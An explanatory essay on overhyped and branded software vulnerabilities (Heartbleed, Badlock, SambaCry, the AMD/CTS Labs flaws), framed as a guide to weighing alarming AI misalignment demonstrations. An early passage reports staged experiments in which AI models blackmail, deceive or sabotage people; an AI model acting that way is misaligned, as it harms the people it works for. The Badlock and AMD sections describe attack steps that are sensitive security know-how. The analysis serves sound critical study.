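# Overhyped and branded software vulnerabilities, and what they teach about alarming demonstrations of AI misalignment

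## How software flaws are reported, rated and given names

A software vulnerability is a defect in a program or chip that lets someone do what the system should forbid, such as read another person's files or take over a machine. Researchers report tens of thousands a year, and most are identified by a catalogue number and remain unknown to anyone but specialists. Since 2014, a few have been given a name, a logo and a website. Some of these branded vulnerabilities deserved the publicity. Others turned out to be minor, hard to exploit, or real but with no documented victims. Security staff had often put other work aside to deal with them before this became clear.

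That record is relevant to a newer kind of warning. AI safety researchers now publish experiments in which an AI model blackmails, deceives or sabotages someone in a situation the researchers set up. Readers have to judge how much a staged result reveals about ordinary use. People in computer security have made similar judgements for more than a decade, and they have sometimes overestimated and sometimes underestimated what a result reveals.

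An exploit is working code, or a procedure, that takes advantage of a vulnerability. A proof of concept is an exploit meant only to show that an attack is possible. The vendor is whoever maintains the software, whether a company or a group of volunteers, and a patch is the vendor's fix. If no patch can remove the defect, the vendor may offer a mitigation, a change that blocks an attack or makes it harder but often slows the software or limits what it can do.

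### Heartbleed, from discovery to patch

Heartbleed, the flaw that started the fashion for logos, was a defect in OpenSSL, free software that websites use to encrypt their traffic. Schneier's *The Human Side of Heartbleed* traces it to a mistake made in 2011 by a German graduate student who was an unpaid volunteer on the project. The defect was in a feature called "heartbeat". As Kuruvilla explains, one computer sends a short piece of text and a number giving its length, and the other must send the same text back. OpenSSL did not check that the number matched the text's actual length. Someone who sent a few characters but claimed to have sent sixty thousand got back those characters plus whatever was next to them in the server's memory. That could include passwords and the private keys with which a site proves its identity.

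Someone noticed the error around 21 March 2014, and Neel Mehta of Google's security team reported it on 1 April. Two days later, engineers at Codenomicon, a Finnish security company, found it independently while testing their own systems with their own tool. Neither team went straight to the public. Under coordinated disclosure, researchers tell the vendor first and publish once a fix is ready or a deadline has passed. They keep the flaw secret until then because knowing that a feature contains a flaw can be enough for a skilled person to find it again, according to *Hype, Marketing, and Unwanted Attention*, guidance from CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that helps researchers and vendors handle flaws.

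During this process a flaw normally gets a CVE identifier, in this case CVE-2014-0160. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a catalogue that the US non-profit MITRE runs with government money. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026), the catalogue held 327,000 records by April 2026, and 502 organisations were authorised to issue identifiers. They can reserve an identifier while a flaw is still secret and fill in the record when the flaw is made public.

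A CVE number only identifies a reported flaw, but people often take it to mean more. *Confusing Value with Enumeration* (Schloegel, Klischies and colleagues, 2025) documents this by tracing 1,803 CVEs that researchers had claimed as their own discoveries in academic papers. For 34% of these, the software's maintainers had either disputed the flaw or not publicly confirmed it. The unconfirmed flaws may still be real, so 34% is not the rate of false claims. In 52 cases, however, the CVE existed even though the developers had openly rejected the flaw. If a project has no numbering authority of its own, a researcher can get a number from an outside body with little or no checking.

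OpenSSL published its advisory on Monday 7 April. According to Black Duck, a software security company, the corrected version, 1.0.1g, came out the same day. The advisory, which Hunt quotes, describes a "missing bounds check" and credits Mehta, but does not use the word Heartbleed.

According to the Los Angeles Times' *How and why the ‘Heartbleed’ bug got its name* (2014), Ossi Herrala, a developer in Codenomicon's Helsinki office, thought of the name Heartbleed on Saturday 5 April, because the heartbeat feature was bleeding information out of memory. A colleague acquired heartbleed.com the same day from people who had used it for song lyrics. An in-house designer drew a heart dripping blood, the staff wrote a list of questions and answers, and the site went live on Monday, after the patch was released.

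Zalewski (2014), writing on a mailing list for open-source security, found it "somewhat perplexing" that Codenomicon had registered a vanity domain two days before anyone told OpenSSL about the bug on its behalf. Finland's national cyber security centre passed on Codenomicon's report on the afternoon of 7 April. OpenSSL already had Mehta's report, so the delay probably did little harm, but Codenomicon could not have counted on that unless it knew of Mehta's work.

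Attackers were quick to exploit Heartbleed. During six hours on 7 and 8 April, someone used it to take about 900 social insurance numbers from the Canada Revenue Agency, which had to close its filing site in the middle of tax season. SecurityWeek's *Canadians’ Tax Data Stolen in Heartbleed Breach* reported that the agency's commissioner had confirmed the theft. A court later gave a student an 18-month conditional sentence for it. In *CHS Hacked via Heartbleed Vulnerability*, Kennedy (2014) also blamed the flaw for a larger breach, which exposed the data of some 4.5 million patients at an American hospital group, but the evidence is weaker because his source was anonymous. The Canadian theft is enough to show that the first famous branded vulnerability was serious and that people exploited it.

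Heartbleed was also easy to exploit. Cryptography Engineering's *Attack of the week* (2014), a blog post from the day after the announcement, contrasts it with BEAST, CRIME and Lucky13, earlier attacks on web encryption that required cryptographic ingenuity. Those attacks had names too, but Codenomicon added the rest of the publicity campaign.

### What a severity rating measures

A CVE number doesn't indicate how severe a flaw is. Severity is usually rated on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. In its current versions, scores up to 3.9 are low, those from 4.0 are medium, those from 7.0 are high and those from 9.0 are critical.

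People nearly always quote the base score, which depends on properties of the flaw itself. These include whether an attacker can reach it over a network or needs physical access to the machine, how much engineering the exploit takes, whether a user has to click on something, and how much the attacker can then read, alter or shut down. The worst flaws allow remote code execution, in which an attacker runs code of their choice on a machine over a network. A flaw is usually less alarming if it works only as a man-in-the-middle attack, where the attacker must already be able to intercept and alter traffic between two parties. It is also usually less alarming if it requires administrator access, the highest ordinary level of control over a computer, because an attacker with that access can do most things anyway.

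None of these inputs measures how many people want to exploit a flaw or how many have tried. Two flaws can both score 9.8 even if criminals exploit one every day and never exploit the other. FIRST, the non-profit that owns the scale, warns in its *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) against using the base score alone to assess risk.

Version 4.0 of CVSS has only 101 possible scores for about 15 million combinations of inputs. FIRST's working group sorted the combinations into 270 sets, asked experts to compare the sets for severity, and ranked the sets with Elo, the algorithm that ranks chess players from the results of their games. A score of 9.8 therefore reflects expert opinion about how severe a flaw is relative to others, and is not based on any count of attacks.

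The base score is also designed to lean towards the worst case. Unless someone supplies information about actual threats and about the system at risk, the calculation uses the most severe values for both, and threat information can only lower the score. FIRST leaves that adjustment to the organisation running the software, while vendors and databases typically publish the base score alone. According to *Vulnerability Metrics*, a page of the US government's National Vulnerability Database, if a vendor announces a flaw without giving details, the database's analysts assume the worst and assign 10.0.

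It also matters who assigns the score. In April 2026 NIST, which runs the database, stopped routinely adding its own scores and began to rely on those from the organisations that issue CVE numbers (Help Net Security, *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs*, 2026). Many of those organisations are vendors, so the only rating of a flaw may now come from the company whose product contains it.

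A separate statistical model, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a given flaw in practice. CERT/CC dates its start to 2019. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers have already exploited. Both help in estimating the base rate, meaning how often something happens across all comparable cases, before anyone looks at the details of one.

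That rate is low, and the number of flaws it applies to is growing fast. Researchers published 48,171 CVEs in 2025. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) reports that by June FIRST expected about 66,000 for the year, mostly because AI tools had begun hunting for flaws. In November, Abdullahi's *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (2026) put the count above 100,000. FIRST's researchers said that attackers use, or probably soon will use, far fewer flaws than are disclosed. As of June, only a small share needed fast action, and that share had held steady. Defenders could not keep up if they treated every high score as an emergency.

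### Who gains from a name

A name helps a flaw stand out among the many identified only by numbers, and the discoverer is the first to benefit. "We've obviously got a lot more name recognition than we did before," Codenomicon's chief executive, David Chartier, told the Guardian for its article *Heartbleed*. He also said that the aim was a safer internet, and the publicity doesn't rule that out. Finders compete for attention. Red Hat, which sells Linux software and has to answer its customers' questions about every named flaw, points out that some finders live on payments for bugs and others need a thesis or an academic career.

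Branding a flaw gives security firms and consultancies something to talk to clients about. It gives journalists a plain word, a picture and a page to link to, instead of a string of digits. According to Axios' *How Heartbleed turned vulnerabilities into brands*, when a serious flaw turned up later in 2014 in Bash, a standard Unix program, the researcher Davi Ottenheimer joked on Twitter that it would not be big until it had a logo. Another researcher replied with a logo and a name, Shellshock, and the name stuck.

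Branding also helps defenders, which its critics sometimes overlook. Identifiers such as CVE-2019-0123 and CVE-2019-0132 are easy to confuse, and mixing them up can lead a team to patch the wrong flaw. Kalzumeus' *What Heartbleed Can Teach The OSS Community About Marketing* (2014) adds that a dedicated site gives everyone one clear explanation to link to.

It is harder to tell whether a name gets a flaw fixed sooner. Cris Thomas of IBM's security testing team told Axios that his colleagues rarely found Heartbleed or most other branded flaws any more, but kept finding old Microsoft flaws known only by bulletin numbers. Red Hat takes the opposite view, citing a 2017 scan that found more than 200,000 devices still open to Heartbleed. Neither is a proper comparison, because Thomas was reporting a tester's experience, and the scan result is hard to interpret without knowing how many devices an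 equally serious unnamed flaw would have left exposed. Chris Wysopal of the security company Veracode made a more modest claim to Axios, that organisations without a mature process for setting priorities fix branded flaws first because customers ask about them.

CERT/CC takes a similar position in its guidance, which says a branded vulnerability is no more dangerous than any other "in any technical sense". But the brand draws attention, which can force a vendor to reorder its work and move staff to the publicized flaw. CERT/CC answers "Maybe" to the question of whether this is good or bad for security. It advises affected vendors to state the facts clearly and accurately, and not to try to suppress what is already public.

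Publicity can also make people take a flaw less seriously. Cimpanu observed in *CERT/CC launches Twitter bot to give security bugs random names* that some experts had come to deride any named bug, and had played down some major flaws just because they had names.

### The Vulnonym experiment

In 2020 CERT/CC tried to give vulnerabilities memorable names that weren't alarming. Its Twitter bot, Vulnonym, gave each new CVE a two-word name, an adjective and a noun, from word lists covering categories such as animals, plants and objects in space. It derived the name from the CVE number using the inverse of Cantor's pairing function, which turns any whole number into a unique pair of whole numbers. (In its standard form it turns 8 into 1 and 2.) One number of the pair can then determine the adjective and the other the noun, so the name doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the flaw. Leigh Metcalf,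 who presented the project, supported naming vulnerabilities but objected that, whatever some researchers wanted people to think, "not every named vulnerability is a severe vulnerability".

Randomly chosen names can still alarm or mislead people. Ctrl.blog's *The entirely predictable problems with the Vulnonym naming scheme* reported that the first name its author saw was "Terrible Meteor". "Filthy Python" was a flaw in a video-conferencing platform and was unrelated to the Python programming language. "Hazy Bit" sounded like a processor fault but was a bug in an antivirus program. Names could also make a serious flaw sound harmless. SecurityWeek's *CERT/CC Seeks to Remove Fear Element From Named Vulnerabilities* gives the example of "Brisk Squirt", a high-risk flaw in Chrome for Android.

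CERT/CC still expected researchers to name their discoveries, and it described the bot as a test of whether people remember names better than numbers. Names chosen without regard to severity can neither exaggerate nor convey it. A 2015 proposal would have followed the World Health Organization's rules for naming diseases, using names that describe the problem without inflating it. Axios recalls it as a neat idea that will never happen. The Christian Science Monitor, covering a similar proposal that year, illustrated the harm a bad label can do with Egypt's 2009 order to slaughter 300,000 pigs in the belief that this would help stop swine flu.

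### Three meanings of "overhyped"

People who call a flaw overhyped may be making any of three complaints, and different evidence settles each.

One way to overhype a flaw is to overstate its severity in the announcement. The flaw exists, but it does less damage, or needs more favourable conditions, than the publicity implied. Anyone with the expertise can check this once the technical details are out, without waiting to see what attackers do. The usual example is Badlock, which its discoverers advertised in 2016 before releasing the details.

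A flaw may also be called overhyped because nobody used it, even though its description may have been fully accurate and the attack may work. Checking whether anyone used a flaw takes years of incident reports, and those reports are incomplete. Even for Heartbleed, the link between the flaw and the largest theft attributed to it depends on unnamed sources. If no attacks are documented, some may still have happened, or the warning may have led defenders to patch in time.

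The remaining complaint is that the claim was false, either because the defect does not exist or because it gives an attacker nothing new. Someone independent can test this by trying to reproduce the result. The 52 CVEs that developers rejected may be examples of false claims, but developers may also have their own reasons to deny a flaw.

None of these complaints applied to Heartbleed, and one can apply to a flaw without the others. People easily confuse them in arguments. A critic who has shown that a flaw has no known victims will often write as if the attack did not work, and a discoverer with a working proof of concept tends to write as if attacks had already begun.

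## The Badlock announcement of 2016

On 22 March 2016 the website badlock.org announced "a crucial security bug in Windows and Samba". Samba is free software that lets Linux and other machines share files and printers with Windows computers, and can also manage an office network's user accounts. The site gave a name, a logo and a date for the patches, 12 April, and almost nothing else. SerNet, a German company that sells Samba support, owned the site. Stefan Metzmacher, a SerNet employee and member of Samba's core development team, had found the bug.

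SerNet advertised Badlock three weeks before anyone outside a small circle could fix or examine it, whereas Codenomicon had waited for the patch before publicising Heartbleed. In its *Severe bug announcement* (2016), SerNet asked administrators to mark the date, predicted exploits soon after the details came out, and mentioned that it was also preparing the patches for its own SAMBA+ product. eWeek's *Badlock Bug Looms Large as April Deadline Nears* quotes more insistent wording from the website: "Please get yourself ready to patch all systems on this day."

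### Three weeks of guessing

Outsiders had to infer the danger from this wording, and many assumed the worst. The security blogger Brian Martin, in *Bad Luck Over The Upcoming Badlock Vulnerability?* (2016), wrote a day after the announcement that a promise of early exploits sounded like remote code execution. Since the flaw affected both Windows and Samba, he guessed that it lay in SMB, the file-sharing protocol both use. Others focused on the word "lock". Metzmacher's name appeared on a ten-year-old file in Samba's source code that seemed to deal with locking, which stops two people from changing the same file at once.

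All of these guesses were wrong, and people who combed through the locking code were wasting their time. SerNet had chosen the name mostly because the domain was free and a web search found nothing else called Badlock, according to heise online's *Badlock*, which drew on an interview with SerNet's co-founder Volker Lendecke.

Companies had to prepare for Badlock without knowing what kind of flaw it was. *getting ready for badlock* (2016), a blog post from before the release, considered a worm, malware that copies itself from machine to machine. It advised companies to decide in advance who had the authority to cut off parts of the network, and to agree with business managers on when that would be justified. This was sensible advice for a remote code execution flaw in Windows file sharing, which nobody outside the project could rule out.

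Many critics feared that the announcement would help attackers more than defenders. Anyone who knew that the flaw affected both Windows and Samba could start looking for it, and the researcher David Litchfield put the odds at 15 to 1 that the details would leak or that someone else would find them first. There is no sign that either happened. When Microsoft (2016) released its patch, it listed the flaw as neither publicly disclosed nor exploited. But SerNet couldn't have known that in March, and a leak would have exposed other people's networks to attack.

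### How the attack works

A Windows domain is a group of computers that share one set of user accounts. A server called the domain controller stores the accounts and passwords. Administrators manage them from their own computers through remote procedure calls, which are requests for another machine to run a function. One family of these functions, SAMR, creates accounts and changes passwords, and another, LSA, handles logins and security policy. Someone who can use SAMR in an administrator's name controls the domain.

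The two machines must first agree on how strongly to protect their calls. Samba's *SAMR and LSA man in the middle attacks possible* lists four levels of protection. NONE provides no protection. With CONNECT, the client proves its identity when the connection opens, but the messages that follow are unprotected. With PKT_INTEGRITY, each message is signed so that tampering can be detected, and PKT_PRIVACY adds encryption.

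Windows and Samba clients normally ask for a protected connection. The flaw was that the servers also accepted SAMR and LSA calls at the CONNECT level, and someone in the middle could change the client's request to that level. heise online describes how an attack might go when an administrator logs in:

1. The administrator's computer asks the domain controller which network port it should use for the directory replication service, a routine part of logging in.
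2. The computer opens a connection to that service. The attacker intercepts the request, changes the service to SAMR and removes the demand for encryption.
3. The computer sends its proof of identity, and the attacker passes it on. The proof is genuine, and nothing in it ties it to the connection for which the computer produced it, so the server accepts it.
4. The server now has an unprotected account-management session open in the administrator's name, and the attacker controls it.

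The attacker can then change every password in the domain or create new administrator accounts. The attack works because these early calls travel directly over TCP, the internet's basic transport protocol, without any integrity check. If the computer sends the calls inside a signed SMB connection, the attacker can't alter them. The main fix was simply to make the server refuse unprotected SAMR and LSA calls.

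In *Badlock*, a talk at a Samba conference that May, Metzmacher (2016) described a working exploit that he had tried himself. It copied a domain's entire account database, including its secret keys, while a new Windows domain controller was joining. He called this "a full takeover" because it would let an attacker run code on every computer in the domain. He later realised that the attacker didn't need to wait for a new controller, since any administrator's login would do.

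The attacker must be able to intercept and alter traffic between a privileged user and the server, and that user has to log in while the attacker is in position. People disagreed about how hard this was. The Register's *Bug hype haters gonna hate hate hate* quotes Michael Gorelik of the security company Morphisec, who said that exploiting Badlock would be "extremely difficult" and would require administrative credentials inside the network. heise online also says the attacker needs administrator access to some machine on the local network, but suggests that a hacked printer could serve as the man in the middle. Metzmacher thought a router with unpatched software would do. Intruders already inside a company can often find such a device, so Gorelik probably overstated the difficulty. But nobody could use Badlock to take over an arbitrary server from the open internet, which was the attack people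 had been preparing for.

### The ratings and the other seven flaws

Microsoft rated the flaw "Important", one step below its top label, "Critical", and classed it as an elevation of privilege, meaning that it lets an attacker gain more control than they should have. It also stated that SMB itself was not vulnerable. Red Hat's *Badlock* gave the same rating. CERT/CC's *Microsoft Windows and Samba may allow spoofing of authenticated users ("Badlock")* (2016) gave the flaw a base score of 8.8 under an older version of CVSS. The score fell to 6.9 once CERT/CC accounted for the official fix and the existence of only proof-of-concept code.

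Microsoft issued one identifier for Windows, CVE-2016-0128. Samba issued eight, because Metzmacher had gone on to audit its other protocols and found related defects. The table summarizes descriptions from The Register and Metzmacher.

| Identifier | Defect in Samba | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2016-2118 | Accepted account-management calls without message protection (Badlock proper) | Act as the logged-in user |
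| CVE-2015-5370 | Many errors in the code for remote procedure calls | Crash Samba, hijack connections, possibly run code |
| CVE-2016-2110 | Did not notice tampering while two machines agreed on signing and encryption | Switch both off, then read or alter traffic |
| CVE-2016-2111 | Domain controller gave out session keys to machines with no right to them | Pose as another computer |
| CVE-2016-2112 | Did not insist on integrity checks for directory traffic | Alter that traffic |
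| CVE-2016-2113 | Did not check servers' certificates | Pose as a legitimate server |
| CVE-2016-2114 | Ignored a setting that made signing mandatory | Alter traffic that administrators believed was signed |
| CVE-2016-2115 | Client did not sign its SMB traffic by default | Alter that traffic |

CVE-2015-5370 is the strongest reason to think that the critics judged Badlock too quickly. According to Red Hat, outside experts scored each CVE in isolation, although this one was in a component that most of the other affected code relied on. Red Hat's example is winbindd, a Samba program that runs on ordinary servers in a domain and gets information about users and groups from the domain controller. It runs as root, the account with full control of a Linux machine. An attacker who hijacked its connection to the controller could crash it and perhaps take over the server by making it run their own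 code.

Red Hat admitted that the conditions were hard to meet. Samba developer Andrew Bartlett was more doubtful, and in *Advice on CVE-2016-2118* (Bartlett, 2016) he told an administrator whose server was a domain member of this kind that the impact was limited to a possible crash. Red Hat didn't describe a working exploit that ran code, so the worst case remained only a possibility. Running code this way would also have required an attacker in the middle of the connection, which makes it a poor basis for a worm.

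### The backlash

When the details came out on 12 April, much of the security world mocked Badlock. The Register called it "Sadlock". The Pwnie Awards, satirical prizes that security researchers give each other, named it the year's most overhyped bug. *The 2016 Pwnie Winner For Most Over-Hyped Bug* (2016) ridiculed the countdown timer, the logo and the media attention, "all for a Denial of Service bug". Several of the flaws allowed denial of service, which means crashing or overloading a system, but the main one let an attacker take over a domain, and its finder had a working exploit. The Register made a similar mistake when it wrote that Badlock was "not really" a privilege-escalation bug, since Microsoft's bulletin classed it as one.

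Other critics were more careful. In *BadLock Vulnerability (CVE-2016-2118)*, Johannes Ullrich (2016) of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, took the flaw seriously but saw "no reason to rush this one". He told readers to patch when they got to it and to keep SMB off networks they didn't trust. Karl Sigler of the security company Trustwave told ITPro, in *Microsoft's Patch Tuesday deals with Badlock Bug*, that administrators should patch as early as possible, but that the flaw didn't deserve a dedicated website and three weeks of build-up. Rapid7 pointed out in *On Badlock for Samba (CVE-2016-2118) and Windows (CVE-2016-0128)* that an attacker in a position to use Badlock probably had worse attacks available already.

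Bartlett made the same point about products that use Samba without signing their SMB traffic. In *Now that the badlock bug and fixes are available* (2016), he told a developer that other man-in-the-middle attacks on such products were much easier than this one, and compared the fix to checking the patio deadbolt while "the front door is unlocked". He thought the new protection did matter for Samba servers acting as domain controllers. His argument is the most convincing one against the hype, partly because he was on the team that wrote the fix.

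In *The next age of strategic surprise* (2016), a mailing-list message, Dave Aitel, who ran the security company Immunity, told those who had laughed at Badlock that they "were all wrong". The message announced his post *The Past Strategic Surprise* (2016), which argued that few widely used protocols could withstand a man-in-the-middle attack, that ordinary attackers could carry one out without a government's resources, and that defenders should worry about such attacks as much as about the memory errors behind famous exploits. In a reply under the same title as the message, Brezinski (2016) traced the core weakness to a 1996 disclosure and said that several people had since mistaken variations of it for something new.

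Aitel and Bartlett both thought that intruders had plenty of ways to tamper with traffic on company networks. Aitel saw this as a reason to worry about the whole class of attack, while Bartlett thought one more such attack changed little on networks already open to the others. If both were right, mocking man-in-the-middle attacks and giving Badlock a countdown were both mistakes.

### Attention and money

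Gorelik's main complaint, which he made to The Register, was that the campaign had distracted IT teams from "dozens of truly severe vulnerabilities". He also told SecurityWeek for its *Microsoft, Samba Patch “Badlock” Vulnerability* that people "crying wolf" could do real harm. Microsoft issued 13 bulletins that day, six of them critical, according to ITPro. Qualys, which sells vulnerability scanners, reported that attackers were already exploiting two flaws covered by another bulletin, MS16-039. An intruder who had got into a Windows machine could use these flaws, neither of which had a logo, to gain administrator access. Cybersecurity Help's *Microsoft Patch Tuesday* also lists flaws in that bulletin as exploited, so SecurityWeek seems to have been wrong when it wrote that Microsoft knew of no attacks using any of the flaws patched that day.

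So there was something more urgent to fix that day, but Gorelik offered no evidence that Badlock delayed anyone in fixing it. A delay would have been difficult on Windows 10, where Microsoft's updates were cumulative and an administrator who rushed to install the Badlock patch got that month's other Windows fixes in the same package. Older versions of Windows had a separate patch for each bulletin, so the order of installation could matter. The clearer harm came in the three weeks beforehand, when staff prepared for an emergency that didn't come.

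SerNet stood to gain from the publicity. Its chief executive, Johannes Loxen, had registered the domain on 11 March. Trend Micro's *Is Badlock Naming and Marketing Doing More Harm Than Good?* quotes a tweet in which he wrote that marketing for the company was "a side effect of course". Martijn Grooten of the security publication Virus Bulletin likes named vulnerabilities, but he thought the marketing department had been too eager. In *It's fine for vulnerabilities to have names*, Grooten (2016) wrote that security professionals should look past publicity to technical details or trusted experts, but that they had neither in this case.

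Some people went further and accused Metzmacher of exploiting his own mistake. Martin quoted a joke that Metzmacher had "camped on his own vuln till he could get paid", and heise online reported claims that the developers had planted the flaw on purpose. The evidence suggests otherwise, since Windows, which Metzmacher didn't write, had the same weakness. By his account, he found the flaw in July 2015, and he and his colleague Jeremy Allison reported it to Microsoft on the 31st. Lendecke told heise online that Microsoft had known since September, when Metzmacher met its staff in person. On either date, Microsoft knew of the flaw roughly six months or more before the public campaign.

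### Ten months of repairs

In its defense, SerNet acknowledged on the Badlock website that there was "a thin line" between drawing attention to a severe flaw and overhyping it, but said its main goal had been to give people a heads-up. The history of the repairs makes that explanation more believable than it sounded at the time.

The work began in June 2015 at a Microsoft event where companies test their products against each other. Codenomicon brought a tool that finds faults by sending malformed data, and one of its packets exposed an error in Samba. Metzmacher reviewed the first fixes and kept finding new problems, about 20 kinds in all. He found Badlock while thinking about these problems.

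The fixes took almost ten months. Red Hat says that by March 2016 there were about 200 patches for the development version of Samba, about half of them for CVE-2015-5370. Older versions needed more. Metzmacher counted 440 patches, affecting 319 files, for Samba 4.2, the oldest version the team still supported. Developers from Red Hat, SUSE and SerNet adapted the fixes for even older versions that their customers used. Allison warned companies such as Apple and Oracle that had written their own software for the same protocols. Red Hat had its packages ready ten minutes before the agreed release time.

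Metzmacher said SerNet announced the date because this release was so large. He had planned to finish the patches three weeks before the release but finished them only 12 days before, so he was still working on them when SerNet went public. He said the announcement finally got more Samba developers, and their employers, interested in helping with tests. According to Red Hat, SerNet wanted customers to set aside time for a difficult update, and the publicity did make top managers at many companies pay attention. Red Hat thought companies that took security more seriously wouldn't have needed the publicity.

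The hundreds of patches show that Samba's code was in poor shape and that the update was large and risky, but they don't measure how dangerous the flaws were. Despite all the testing, the release broke some guest logins and cut some machines off from their domain controllers, and Samba didn't fix these faults until 2 May. Administrators of Samba servers therefore had good reason to want advance notice and to avoid installing the patches in a panic.

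SerNet could have given that notice without the alarm. It could have said that a large Samba update was coming on 12 April, that it would change default settings and might cause trouble with older clients, and that an attacker would have to intercept traffic to exploit the most serious flaw. That last detail would have told attackers something, but SerNet's actual hints already had people searching the source code. Calling the bug "severe" was defensible, since it could give an attacker control of a whole domain. Badlock sounded like an emergency because SerNet advised patching all systems on the day of the update and predicted early exploits.

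### SambaCry, a year later

The kind of flaw people had feared in 2016 turned up in Samba the following year. It became known as SambaCry, after WannaCry, a worm that had spread through Windows machines that same month. Samba's *Remote code execution from a writable share* describes how a client could upload a file containing program code to a shared folder and then make the server run it. The code ran as root, according to Red Hat's *CVE-2017-7494*. The attacker needed permission to write to the folder, and Red Hat's own systems blocked the attack by default, but the attacker didn't have to intercept anything or wait for an administrator to log in.

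The Hacker News' *Remember SambaCry?* (2017) reported that researchers had found nearly 485,000 Samba machines exposed to the internet. Ubuntu's *CVE-2017-7494* (2017) gives 24 May as the date the SambaCry flaw was published. Security Affairs reported the researcher Omri Ben Bassat's finding that attackers began using the flaw about a week later. They installed software that used victims' computers to generate Monero, a cryptocurrency. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, recorded the same campaign on honeypots, machines that researchers leave exposed to attract attackers. SambaCry is now in the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws, according to stack.watch's *samba samba CVE-2017-7494 in Samba and Debian Products* (2017).

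Badlock seems to have had no such history. SerNet predicted exploits soon after publication, and Rapid7 expected public and private ones eventually. Cybersecurity Help's *Man-in-the-middle attack in Samba* lists no public exploit and uses the CVSS code for a flaw with no reported attacks. Someone may still have used Badlock unnoticed, since an intruder who changes passwords in an administrator's name leaves traces that look like an administrator's work. But SambaCry attackers could scan the internet for targets and try each one remotely, while a Badlock attacker first had to break into a particular company's network and then wait for an administrator to log in.

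## The AMD processor flaws of 2018 and the short sellers

On 12 March 2018 CTS Labs, a small security company in Tel Aviv, told the chipmaker AMD about 13 flaws in AMD's newest processors and chipsets. The next day it published a white paper about them on a new website, amdflaws.com. SerNet had at least told Microsoft about Badlock months before it told the public. CTS Labs sorted the AMD flaws into four groups and named them Masterkey, Ryzenfall, Fallout and Chimera.

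The announcement came two months after researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, flaws in processors from Intel and other makers, so customers were already nervous about chips. In its press release, CTS Labs (2018) called the notice "a severe security advisory". Its chief executive, Ido Li On, told the news site Motherboard that the flaws were "probably as bad as it gets in the world of security". In *Security Researchers Publish Ryzen Flaws, Gave AMD 24 hours Prior Notice*, Cutress (2018) noted that CTS Labs had registered the website's address on 22 February and hired a public relations firm, and that some journalists seemed to have had the story early.

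The white paper left out the technical details, and CTS Labs said at first that it would never publish them. As in the three weeks before Badlock, outsiders had little to go on except the tone of the announcement. They also found a disclaimer, quoted in PC Gamer's *AMD's supposed chip security flaws are being called into question*, in which CTS Labs warned that it might have "an economic interest in the performance of the securities" of the companies it wrote about.

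### A bet on AMD's collapse

A short seller borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back for less. On the day of the announcement, the short seller Viceroy Research published what it called an obituary for AMD. Viceroy claimed that AMD was worth $0.00 and would have to file for bankruptcy. Gamers Nexus' *Assassination Attempt on AMD by Viceroy Research & CTS Labs* (2018) quotes Viceroy's demand that AMD stop selling the affected chips "in the interest of public safety".

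Viceroy published a 25-page report soon after the CTS Labs announcement. Vice's *Can AMD Vulnerabilities Be Used to Game the Stock Market?* puts the gap at a little over 30 minutes, while Cutress (2018), in *Our Interesting Call with CTS-Labs*, puts it at three hours. Even three hours is very little time to produce a report of that length. Viceroy's founder, Fraser Perring, told Vice that an anonymous tipster had sent him the CTS Labs findings the week before, and he was open about having bet against AMD's shares.

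Investors took little notice. According to Axios' *AMD chip flaw disclosure report met with industry skepticism*, AMD's shares finished the day higher. Two days later, Vice reported them at $11.40, about 1% below their price before the announcement.

Both firms denied working together, and Vice found no evidence that they had, but CTS Labs did little to remove the suspicion. When Cutress and a colleague asked what kind of client had ordered the research, without asking for a name, Li On said he had to leave the call. Cutress also reported that CTS Labs' finance chief, Yaron Luk-Zilberman, was listed as president of a hedge fund in a 2018 filing with the US financial regulator.

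CTS Labs' choice of target also looked odd. It first studied chips from ASMedia, a Taiwanese manufacturer, and found the Chimera weaknesses in them. It turned to AMD only when it learned that AMD had hired ASMedia to design a chipset. According to Cutress, ASMedia's chips were also on tens of millions of motherboards built for Intel processors. CTS Labs confirmed in interviews that boards with three of those chips had the same weaknesses, yet it named its website after AMD alone. It had a partial excuse, because AMD had built ASMedia's design into its own product, whereas on Intel boards the motherboard maker had added a separate chip.

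### What the secure processor does

Each affected processor contains a second, smaller one, which AMD calls the Secure Processor. It starts before the main processor and protects secrets that the rest of the computer isn't supposed to have access to. On a laptop, these can include the keys used to prove that nobody has tampered with the machine. On a server, it runs Secure Encrypted Virtualization, which encrypts the memory of each customer's virtual machine (a simulated computer that shares the hardware with others) so that the company running the server can't read it.

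The Secure Processor runs its own software (firmware), which is stored on the same motherboard chip as the BIOS, the program that starts the computer. Anyone with administrator access can usually install a BIOS update. AMD therefore signs its firmware cryptographically, and the Secure Processor is supposed to reject any firmware without a valid signature.

Masterkey defeated that check. CTS Labs explained to TechPowerUp (2018) that a small program permanently stored in the chip runs first and verifies the beginning of the firmware. The firmware then loads the rest of its modules, and at that stage an attacker could get unsigned code accepted. The attacker would install a doctored BIOS update and wait for the machine to restart.

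Attackers could use Ryzenfall and Fallout to attack the Secure Processor through the channel that the main processor uses to send it requests. Some of the flaws let an attacker reach memory that Windows reserves for login secrets. Others gave access to System Management Mode, a state of the main processor with more power than the operating system, which ordinary security software can't inspect.

Chimera concerned the Promontory chipset rather than the Secure Processor. The chipset passes data between the processor and devices such as USB ports and disks. CTS Labs said that ASMedia had left backdoors in its firmware and circuits that an attacker could use to take over the chipset and reach the computer's memory.

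The table combines Cutress's list of products with AMD's assessment of what happens after a restart, which ServeTheHome reproduced in *AMD Confirms CTS-Labs Exploits Requiring Admin Access*. EPYC is AMD's server line, and the others are for desktops and laptops. Not every flaw in a group affected every product listed.

| Group | Products | What an attacker could do | After a restart |
|---|---|---|---|
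| Masterkey | EPYC and Ryzen; possibly Ryzen Pro and Ryzen Mobile | Replace the Secure Processor's firmware | The change remains |
| Ryzenfall | Ryzen, Ryzen Pro, Ryzen Mobile | Read and alter protected memory; in one case run code in the Secure Processor | The attacker must start again |
| Fallout | EPYC | Read and alter protected memory | The attacker must start again |
| Chimera | Ryzen, Ryzen Pro | Take over the chipset and reach memory through it | The attacker must start again |

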